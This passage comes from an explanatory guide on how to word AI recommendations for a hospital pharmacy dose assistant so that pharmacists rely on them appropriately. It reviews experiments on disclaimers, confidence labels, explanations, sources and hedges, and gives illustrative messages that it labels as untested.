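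The physicians' comments fit that explanation. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of those seven had seen the single recommendation. One "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Some who saw Options to Consider disliked having to reconcile the options, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Among those who saw Options to Avoid, 23 wrote that they would rather hear what to do than what not to do. Eight physicians complained of added burden, none of them in the single-recommendation group. However, usability ratings did not differ significantly between the formats, so a satisfaction survey might not have revealed which one worked best.

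The label "Recommended Treatment" sounds firmer than the message the physicians read, which began, "Sepsis AI identified a treatment plan you may want to consider." The message then gave the estimated risk and said the estimate came from 100 similar patients. The experiment compared kinds of advice, so it doesn't show whether "we recommend" works better than "you may want to consider".

Lists may suit other tasks. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial improved with an AI that listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. However, considering alternatives is a large part of diagnosis, and the trial did not compare the list with a single diagnosis. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that designers should ask how each piece of AI information affects a person's reasoning, not only whether the person accepts it. They watched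 25 physicians think aloud about sepsis cases and found that the physicians valued information that supported the right part of the decision and added to what they already knew.

For the dose assistant, the best default is probably a single dose that the pharmacist can edit. If the interval were a separate item, pharmacists could adjust one part of a recommendation, much as the physicians in the sepsis experiment did. But almost all of those physicians had at least five years of intensive care experience, and a newly qualified pharmacist may not know which part of a poor recommendation to change.

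### Tone

A friendly or expert-sounding message can raise acceptance without making the advice any better. *Rel-A.I.* (2024) found that people relied more on language models that used greetings and displays of competence. The study is dated, since both the models and people's experience with them have changed, but it is a reason to leave out phrases such as "I'm happy to help" and "as your dosing expert", which don't help the pharmacist judge whether a dose is right.

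Politeness may not always do harm. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* includes a quiz experiment by Pak and colleagues in which a chatbot mixed invented answers with correct ones. According to the experiment's title, a polite AI "mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations". With so little evidence, choosing a plain tone is mostly a matter of judgment.

The tone of the message also has to match what the organization says elsewhere. The same review argues that promoting an AI tool as reliable or already vetted invites people to treat its output as checked. A hospital that announces an "expert-approved" assistant in its newsletter may undo the effect of a careful message on the screen.

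### Adding a standing disclaimer

Many AI products show the same message with every recommendation. This standing message is usually a disclaimer that the AI can be wrong. The best result for a standing message comes from Bo and colleagues' experiment with law-school questions and jars of beans. In their disclaimer, they told people to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and explained that the model might not have all the details of their situation.

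Each participant saw either plain advice or one of three altered versions. One version highlighted uncertain words, and another removed the direct answer. In the version without the direct answer, GPT-4o's advice on the logic questions gave reasons for an option without naming it. For the jars, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans, the advice set out the calculation but left the last step to the reader.

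These are the results on the logic questions when the advice differed from a person's first answer:

| Version | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Direct answer removed | 58% | 37% |

Removing the answer worked much like highlighting. People followed wrong advice less often, but they also followed right advice less often, although this second drop could be due to chance. The disclaimer was the only version where people gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice.

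On the jars, no version improved the balance between relying on advice too much and too little. People who saw the disclaimer were less likely to move almost all the way to a bad estimate (21%, against 32% with plain advice). They were also less likely to do so with a good estimate (39% against 47%), though that difference could be chance. Removing the last step of the calculation made people much less likely to move toward a bad estimate at all (57% against 85%), but also less likely to move toward a good one (67% against 91%).

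The disclaimer added only a little work for readers. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, people given an unfinished calculation spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice, and Bo and colleagues suggest that finishing the calculation may not have seemed worth the effort. People also spent longer on highlighted advice, and they may not have understood that the colors marked unlikely words rather than doubtful claims. To explain the difference between the tasks, the researchers note that the advice on the jars was longer and more detailed. Another possible reason is that readers can check an argument against the passage in a logic question but cannot count beans hidden in the middle of a jar, so a reminder to verify may have helped them less with the jars. The experiment did not test this explanation.

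The evidence for the disclaimer is also weak. The improvement in balance had a p-value of 0.04 and was the only one of twelve such comparisons to reach significance, so it could be due to chance. The disclaimer group did not give significantly more correct answers than the group with plain advice.

A more familiar warning had no detectable effect in another trial. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students read three cases, each written to fit two diagnoses. For each case, they chose one diagnosis and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other. Half the students also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

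This result leaves open whether warnings can work. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with the warning roughly halving the odds of a student changing diagnosis or more than doubling them. The students also gave the AI's advice little weight to begin with, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial could not show whether students followed the advice too often or too seldom. The warning may have had one benefit. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who did not, though this difference could also be due to chance.

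The two warnings also contain different instructions. With "Check important info," readers must decide what is important and what to check it against. Bo and colleagues used their disclaimer to ask readers to fit the advice to their own problem, and they gave a reason. That wording may have helped, but the studies differed in too many other ways to tell.

A hospital's dose assistant is what *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* calls an organization-backed advisor, a system that people reasonably take to speak for the organization. The review found few direct studies of how people respond to errors from such advisors, so it relied mostly on experiments in similar settings, including the two above. It concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined. In one experiment, casting doubt on AI as a source made people more skeptical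 of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Describing where an AI tends to fail was more promising, and helped people catch errors in three kinds of task.

Organizations may also want a disclaimer for legal reasons, but according to the review, it probably offers little protection. The review cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

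A short standing reminder takes little effort to add, and it may have helped on the logic questions. The hospital should not count it as a safeguard, particularly since people may stop noticing a line they see on every order. If there is room for only one sentence, a fact about the order that the pharmacist can check is probably more useful.

### A default message for the pharmacist

Suppose the assistant recommends 500 mg every 12 hours on a standard adult order. Both messages below are illustrations whose wording nobody has tested. The first is weak:

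> "Hi! I'm your expert dosing partner. Options to consider: 500 mg every 8 hours, 500 mg every 12 hours or 750 mg every 12 hours. Avoid 1,000 mg every 8 hours. AI can make mistakes. Check important information."

The greeting and the claim to expertise may make the pharmacist more likely to accept both right and wrong doses. The pharmacist has to choose among three doses without any relevant facts, then read a warning about a fourth that they may never have considered. The last two sentences do not identify anything to check.

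A better default would be:

> "Suggested dose: 500 mg. Interval: every 12 hours. You can change either one.
>
> This suggestion uses today's weight (62 kg) and the kidney test of 3 March. Compare both with the chart.
>
> If you are not sure, hold the order and call the prescriber."

If the hospital has measured the assistant's accuracy on this type of order, the claim for that evidence band can follow the dose. The support for the other parts varies:

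| Part of the message | Evidence | What is judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Appears when the order opens | Physicians who had an accurate AI from the start made better final decisions in the trial by Everett and colleagues, though not better scores overall | Applying this to pharmacists, and only to orders where the assistant is the more accurate of the two |
| One dose | In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, one recommendation led to better decisions than a list to avoid | Preferring one dose to a short list, since that difference could be chance |
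| "You can change either one" | Physicians in the same experiment seemed to improve poor advice by adjusting it | Expecting pharmacists to adjust doses as well |
| "Suggested" and no greeting | *Rel-A.I.* found that greetings and displays of competence raised reliance | The word "suggested", which nobody has compared with "recommended" here |
| Weight and test date | *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* found more reliable effects from features that make advice easier to verify, such as sources | Choosing these two facts, which expose only some errors |
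| "Compare both with the chart" | A reminder to verify helped on one of two tasks in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, and a vaguer warning made no detectable difference in the trial by Kıyak and colleagues | Expecting a specific instruction to work better than a general one |
| "Not sure? Hold the order and call the prescriber" | Marcoccia and colleagues found that people almost stopped declining to answer when wrong advice was available | The whole sentence, because they did not test any wording that might prevent this |

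The last line is the easiest to cut if pharmacists find the message too long. It is there because missing an overdose is far worse than making a phone call, and because pharmacists who are only offered a dose to accept or change may feel that calling means they have failed to finish the job.

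## Wording recommendations backed by strong evidence

In the invented hospital, the assistant was right on 97% of standard adult orders and the pharmacists on 90%. Querying many of the assistant's doses would waste time and delay treatment, so the message should give the pharmacist a good reason to accept. But about 3% of these doses are wrong, and the message shouldn't lead the pharmacist to stop looking for them.

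Encouraging acceptance makes sense only where the evidence is strong, and even on standard adult orders the net benefit is small. The harm values used earlier are 1 unit for a needless query and 20 for a missed wrong dose. If a message raised acceptance of right and wrong doses alike by ten percentage points, pharmacists handling 1,000 standard adult orders would make 97 fewer needless calls and release three more wrong doses, reducing harm by 97 − 60 = 37 units. Over 1,000 orders for adults with reduced kidney function, the same message would prevent 85 needless calls but let through 15 more wrong doses, increasing harm by 300 − 85 = 215 units.

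A better message would also help the pharmacist find the wrong doses. The writer can choose among several kinds of supporting information, shown here with illustrations whose wording nobody has tested:

| What the message adds | Example |
|---|---|
| Confidence label | "High confidence" |
| Percentage | "97% confident" |
| Plain sentence | "This is the widely accepted dose for adults." |
| Source | The relevant line of the hospital's dosing guide |
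| Explanation | "No reduction needed, because the kidney test is normal." |
| Accuracy on similar cases | "Right on 582 of 600 past orders like this one" |

### Confidence labels, percentages and plain sentences

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of these formats. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All participants lived in the United States and already used AI regularly.

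In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. The researchers randomly assigned one of six formats:

- the answer alone
- a label below the answer giving high or low confidence
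- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence that sounded more or less sure.

For labetalol, the more confident wording was that the dose is "widely accepted", and the less confident wording was that "not all the sources I checked agree on this information". Either wording could appear with the right or the wrong dose.

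Participants first rated the answer without knowing whether it was right. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, accuracy ratings averaged 3.77 out of 5 when the confidence shown was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so showing high rather than low confidence raised accuracy ratings about as much as being right did.

The choice of format mattered even less. Participants trusted answers with a confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage, but no format changed trust significantly compared with showing the answer alone. The differences between formats disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust then rose by an average of 0.45 points for right answers and fell by an average of 1.42 for wrong ones.

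Warren and colleagues found that trust dropped slightly more when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. This may be partly because confident answers started with better ratings, so trust had further to fall. One interviewee, imagining such an error, said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

These results measure only perceptions. Participants looked at a single screenshot and made no decisions, so the experiment can't show which format would lead pharmacists to release correct doses and stop incorrect ones.

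The interviews revealed a problem that ratings could easily miss, which is that people disagreed about what confidence meant. Some of them even changed their reading during the conversation. If the dose assistant showed "85% confident", these readings could lead a pharmacist to quite different actions:

| Reading of "85% confident" | What a pharmacist might do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Query the dose, because a 15% chance of error is well above the 4.8% threshold |
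| 85% of the answer is right | Look for the faulty part, such as the interval |
| 85% of the answer comes from the source | Accept the dose if the source is a good one |
| The AI has already verified the answer | Skip the check |

The last reading is the most dangerous. One interviewee said that if an AI was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". There were only eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, so the interviews show that these readings exist but not how common they are among pharmacists. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, even though they disagreed about what the numbers measured.

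Confidence labels can change decisions as well as opinions. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with scripted AI advice that was right half the time. The advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. When right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between people's first and final answers. When those labels were reversed, it rose by only 2 points.

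The misleading labels caused both errors. People were more likely to give up a correct answer for wrong advice if the advice was labeled high-confidence, and they mostly rejected correct advice that was labeled low-confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a good reason not to print a confidence label until the team has checked its calibration. The invented assistant, for example, was most overconfident where its stated confidence was highest.

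### Accuracy on similar past cases

The hospital can show how often the assistant was right on orders of the same type instead of showing the assistant's own confidence. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of figure with 272 people. Participants read a short table about a person, with details such as age, education and weekly working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000. They made 40 of these judgments and found out after each one whether they were right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

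To find similar cases, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the AI's successes and mistakes. This model, a decision tree, sorted people into groups. The screen then showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, for example 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%. Other participants saw less information or none:

| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
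| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the people who saw the AI's confidence score or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than those without AI, and they made only one or two more correct judgments out of 40. The groups that used the AI did not differ significantly in how they rated it, including how much they trusted it.

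Stating the AI's overall accuracy probably failed because the figure was the same for every prediction, so it didn't help people choose when to follow the AI. People who knew about the 80% accuracy had 31% higher odds of following the AI than people who saw the prediction alone, but they were not much better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

A figure that varies from case to case can help people decide whether to follow an AI, but it can also mislead them. The researchers picked the cases so that the confidence score and the accuracy on similar cases were both below 80% for four of the AI's eight errors and above 80% for the other four. When the figures were low, the odds of following the AI's error were 39% lower with a confidence score and 45% lower with accuracy on similar cases than with the prediction alone. When the figures were high, the odds were 2.8 times those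 with the prediction alone for a confidence score and 1.9 times for accuracy on similar cases. The differences between the two formats could be due to chance.

These results don't match a claim in the abstract of *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a journal article that presents the 272-person study to physicians. The abstract describes information about similar cases as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". In the original results, people followed those errors more often when they saw this information than when they saw the prediction alone, though it may have done less harm than a confidence score. The abstract correctly reports that showing overall accuracy did not significantly improve decisions, but it omits that confidence scores worked about as well as accuracy on similar cases.

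Earlier studies also support telling people where an AI does well. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) had 225 people identify fake reviews and classify satellite images and birds. They found that describing how the AI performed on particular groups of cases could make people and AI more accurate together.

Accuracy on similar orders is a practical measure because the hospital already has the figures and knows what they count. It's harder to know what a model's confidence measures. But the accuracy figure is the same for every standard adult order, so it can't help the pharmacist tell the 582 right doses from the 18 wrong ones. It can only help them treat these orders differently from children's orders, where the assistant did much worse. To find the errors among standard adult orders, the pharmacist needs information about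 each order.

Participants in Behzad and colleagues' experiment also learned the right answer moments after each decision, which may have taught them how much weight to give the figures. A pharmacist may never find out that a dose was slightly wrong, and so may need training to get the same benefit.

### When explanations inform and when they persuade

An explanation that makes a dose sound right without giving pharmacists facts to check will lead them to accept more wrong doses as well as more right ones.

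Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how much the style of an explanation matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

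None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. A further analysis suggested that explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, but people took longest to decide after reading them. Removing persuasive language from an explanation is therefore not enough to prevent overreliance, since the neutral version had the clearest effect on how often people followed the AI.

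Explanations have worked much better on another task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and LSAT logic questions. The AI answered six out of ten questions correctly in both comparisons.

On the visual puzzles, 100 people had to work out which shape completed a pattern. Those without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities to its answer made no significant difference. In a smaller study with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8% but made people more confident.

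The results for the 80 people who answered the logic questions were quite different:

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the AI's own explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to score above the AI's 60%, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Probabilities may have been unhelpful here because the model, ChatGPT-5, often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

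The size of this effect is uncertain. Each group had only 20 people, all students with backgrounds in science and technology, and they answered only ten questions. The paper also reports the same test statistic for final accuracy and for the correction of errors, so one may be a mistake.

A likely reason for the contrast is that people could check the explanations on one task but not on the other. Readers can compare an explanation of a logic question with the passage it describes, but on a visual puzzle they have to translate the words back into shapes. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people couldn't tell for certain from a student's details whether the student had passed. This would fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar about words and shapes, but note that their tasks also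 differed in the models used and the quality of the explanations, so the experiments can't isolate the cause.

Contradictions in an explanation can also help operators avoid relying on a wrong answer. In the preregistered experiment described earlier, from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong answers. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model. When the explanation of a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on that answer less than when the explanation was consistent or when there was none. But only 3 of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contained a contradiction, so readers can't count on finding one. Having a model tidy up its explanations before operators see them might remove this useful clue.

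"500 mg every 12 hours is a safe and well-established choice" mostly persuades the pharmacist, while "No reduction, because the kidney test of 3 March was normal" gives them a test result to compare with the chart. Both sentences are illustrations, and nobody has tested their wording.

### Showing the source where the decision happens

People say they want sources. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common ways of checking an answer, while asking the AI about its confidence was among the least common. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources reduced over-reliance. They also raised reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did.

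Participants in that experiment clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026, *Show me the evidence*), so some of the benefit may have come from seeing a reputable name rather than from reading the source. Seeing a reputable name would be a weak safeguard with a dose assistant, which could cite the hospital's own guide and still apply it to the wrong kidney test.

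*Show me the evidence* reports an experiment that made checking easier. In it, 208 people assessed eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two evidence documents that they could open with buttons on the same screen. For each one, they could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none.

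Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation did not significantly affect these choices, but it did affect how much people read. Of those who saw no real explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. A good explanation can save time, but it can also lead people to skip the evidence that would have exposed a mistake.

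The experiment does not show how much the documents themselves reduced over-reliance, because all participants had access to them. Participants also had up to five minutes per claim, and a pharmacist with forty orders does not have that long for each one. The difference in opening rates is still large enough to suggest that the dose message should show the test result itself, or at least open it on the same screen, rather than link to another system.

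### A message for standard adult orders

The message needs to include the one check that would catch the most remaining errors. Suppose the team reviews the 18 standard adult orders where the assistant was wrong and finds that 11 relied on a kidney test taken before the patient's kidney function declined. If pharmacists always looked for a newer result and corrected the dose, 7 errors would remain in 600 orders, or about 1.2%. These figures are invented, but a real team could do the same count.

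The message for this band might then read as follows. It is another illustration whose wording nobody has tested:

> "Suggested dose: 500 mg. Interval: every 12 hours. You can change either one. In our tests, the assistant's dose matched our senior pharmacists' choice on 582 of 600 past orders for adults with normal kidney function. This dose is based on the normal kidney test result from 3 March. Check for a newer result, then complete your usual checks."

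The second paragraph gives the reason to accept the recommendation. It specifies who decided what counted as right and which orders the hospital tested, so it is less ambiguous than "97% confident". It also reports a count instead of promising 97% accuracy on future orders, a promise the statistical rule described earlier would not allow.

The figure could still lead pharmacists to accept too many recommendations. In the fact-checking experiment, some participants judged evidence credible merely because it included statistics, and Behzad and colleagues found that a high accuracy figure made people more likely to follow unflagged errors. The message therefore puts the check after the figure, although nobody has tested whether this sequence matters. The hospital should also show the equivalent figure for other types of order, including the 63 out of 100 for children, so that pharmacists don't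 see only the impressive figures.

The third paragraph is the part that can help the pharmacist tell right doses from wrong ones within the band. It mentions a single check because pharmacists would be more likely to skim a long list, but it keeps the usual checks so that the pharmacist doesn't treat the kidney test as the only possible problem. If the software can search the chart for newer results, it should do so, and the message should name something the software can't see, such as a test from another hospital or a change in the patient's condition that morning.

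If a newer test shows reduced kidney function, the order no longer belongs in this band, and "582 of 600" no longer applies to it. The software should then recalculate the dose and replace the message with the one for kidney patients.

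## Wording recommendations when evidence is incomplete

The message for standard adult orders depends on a recent, normal kidney test. Some orders arrive without one, and on others the chart and the dosing guide conflict. The assistant may still produce a dose, in the same fluent prose it uses for other orders. Writers often respond by adding a hedge, a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that weakens a claim. Hedges can make people more careful, but the pharmacist rarely learns from them what is wrong or what to do about it.

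### Four kinds of incomplete evidence

Evidence can be incomplete in at least four ways, and the pharmacist would respond differently to each. Nobody has tested the wording of the examples.

| Situation | What the message should name | What the operator can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed fact is missing | The fact, and the date of the last known value | Find the fact or have someone measure it | "The chart has no weight for this patient. Ask the ward to weigh the patient, then enter the weight to get a dose." |
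| Sources conflict | Both sources, and what each recommends | Decide which source applies, or ask someone who can | "The hospital guide gives 5 mg a day and the manufacturer gives 10 mg. Check which applies to this patient." |
| The case is unlike those tested | The unusual feature | Work out the answer without the tool | "This patient weighs 190 kg. We have not tested the assistant above 150 kg. Work out the dose yourself." |
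| The request is ambiguous | The possible readings | Ask the person who made the request | "The order says 'continue home dose', but the chart lists two: 250 mg and 500 mg. Ask the prescriber which one they meant." |

A pharmacist who saw "I'm not sure" on all four orders might carefully recalculate the ambiguous one and still give the wrong dose, because only the prescriber knows what the order meant. When sources conflict, the message should show both figures, since neither source supports a compromise of 7.5 mg. For the 190 kg patient, another blood test wouldn't help, because the missing evidence is about the assistant.

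Research on longer AI answers supports telling readers which part is doubtful, why it is doubtful and what they can do next. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people read AI-written texts and mark anything they doubted. Readers had to find the doubtful part, judge what the doubt meant and decide how to respond. A confidence score helps mainly with finding the doubtful part. The researchers then built a tool that attached an explanation and possible responses to each doubtful passage. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient than confidence cues did. This was a small study of general reading, but the same three pieces of information fit easily into a dose message.

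The hospital shouldn't rely on the assistant to notice these situations unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) includes 471 answers that language models gave to questions that lacked essential context. The models stated an assumption or mentioned the gap in only 27 (5.7%), and 52% of the answers were wrong.

Some kinds of ambiguity also seem harder for models to detect than others. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had models choose puzzle pieces by following a person's instructions. The models reported more uncertainty when the instructions were vaguer. When the researchers added look-alike pieces instead, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the reported uncertainty barely changed. The models tended to choose a look-alike almost as confidently as the right piece.

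Ordinary software rules can catch much of this. They can check whether a weight is missing, whether a kidney test is older than a set limit, whether the patient falls outside the tested range, and whether more than one home dose matches the order. Each rule can then trigger its own message.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters who seems to be uncertain. (This experiment is separate from the earlier one on explanations and sources.) They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, so the experiment is weak evidence of how accurate AI is now, but it is still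 useful evidence about readers.

In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One group read first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other read impersonal ones such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
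| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect compared with no hedges. They lowered people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. People without AI scored highest, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

The overall figures make the first-person hedge look stronger, but a comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within each group complicates this. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory:

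| Type of hedge | Followed right answers, without and with the hedge | Followed wrong answers, without and with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% and 89.2% | 56.4% and 48.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% and 83.1% | 67.2% and 52.0% |

The impersonal hedges changed people's responses to hedged answers more than the first-person hedges did, but they also made people reject more right answers. First-person hedges may have done better overall partly because they made people more careful with every answer, including the unhedged ones. However, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

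The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. A hedge could still help by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A hedge is much less likely to help a pharmacist who has nowhere to look or no time to look.

People also guessed at the reasons for the hedges. Readers of first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while readers of impersonal hedges more often thought that the sources conflicted or the question was hard (51.5% against 41.3%). A few suspected that the system was avoiding liability. If the real reason is a missing kidney test, the message should state that, because the pharmacist may otherwise assume a different reason.

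The strength of a hedge also affects reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer to a trivia question 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Still, when answers are usually right, a phrase that cuts reliance to 4% would keep people from relying on most of the correct ones.

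### Whether hedges help people tell right from wrong

Hedges are most useful when they appear on wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people who read recorded conversations from the puzzle task. In each conversation, a person told an AI which piece to place but could not see what the AI had done. Participants took that person's position and said whether they would accept the move. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

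| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description, with hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

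With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Well-placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did. However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to hedge, and a tool in actual use would not have those answers.

The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty had the same wording but were much less useful. About 69% of the moves they marked were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. They also lowered acceptance of the correct moves they marked from 87% to 49%. Participants only said what they would do, so the sizes of these effects may differ in real work.

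The precise description is the easiest part to copy. Without any estimate of uncertainty, it cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. The dose assistant could do the same by stating which weight and test result it used and how it interpreted the order.

Hedges that models add without being asked are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging predicted errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

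A team can look for a better trigger for warnings in its own test results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the hospital's 1,000 past orders had no recent kidney test, and the assistant was wrong on 32 of them (40%), compared with 68 of the other 920 (7%). A warning on those 80 orders would mark about a third of all the errors and only 48 right doses. Putting "I'm not sure" on a random half of all orders would mark about 50 wrong doses and 450 right ones. This comparison takes little work once a team has run its tool on past cases.

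### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

Software can also show uncertainty visually, and for single words, steps in the reasoning or the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang compared these levels in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the answer's links or search the web on the same screen.

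One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw darker shading behind words with higher model uncertainty, and a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with an uncertainty score. The fourth saw a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
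| Nothing | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 64.8% |
| Steps in the reasoning | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 61.7% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, whereas highlighting uncertain words made people rely on it less in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Some participants found the shading helpful for deciding what to check, and others called it "visual noise".

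The diagram is more worrying for a hospital because people who saw it checked outside sources less than people shown no uncertainty information, even though they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the uncertainty information in place of outside checking. One participant who saw the diagram did not check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

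The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers calculated the scores. The scores were also uncalibrated, and calibrated ones might have worked differently. Even so, a team that adds a detailed display should compare how often people open the chart before and after, because the display may look thorough enough that people stop checking the chart.

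For a dose message, a sentence about the doubtful input is probably better than any of these displays. With "The kidney test is 11 months old", the pharmacist can see which input is doubtful without having to interpret a color or score. The button that opens the laboratory record can go beside the sentence.

### Asking for the missing fact first

If a missing fact could change the dose and the pharmacist can get it quickly, the software should usually ask for it before showing a dose. The earlier threshold for a query, a 4.8% chance of error, is a starting point for deciding when to ask. For example, the software should ask for a current kidney test if the result would change a drug's dose on 10% of orders, but if it would change the dose on only 2%, the software can show the dose and mention that the test is old. The threshold for asking the pharmacist could be lower than 4.8%, because looking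 up a result takes less time than calling a prescriber.

Models seldom ask for clarification on their own. In the puzzle task, when they saw the pieces as images, they asked about 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, depending on the model. A rule in the software makes the question appear more reliably.

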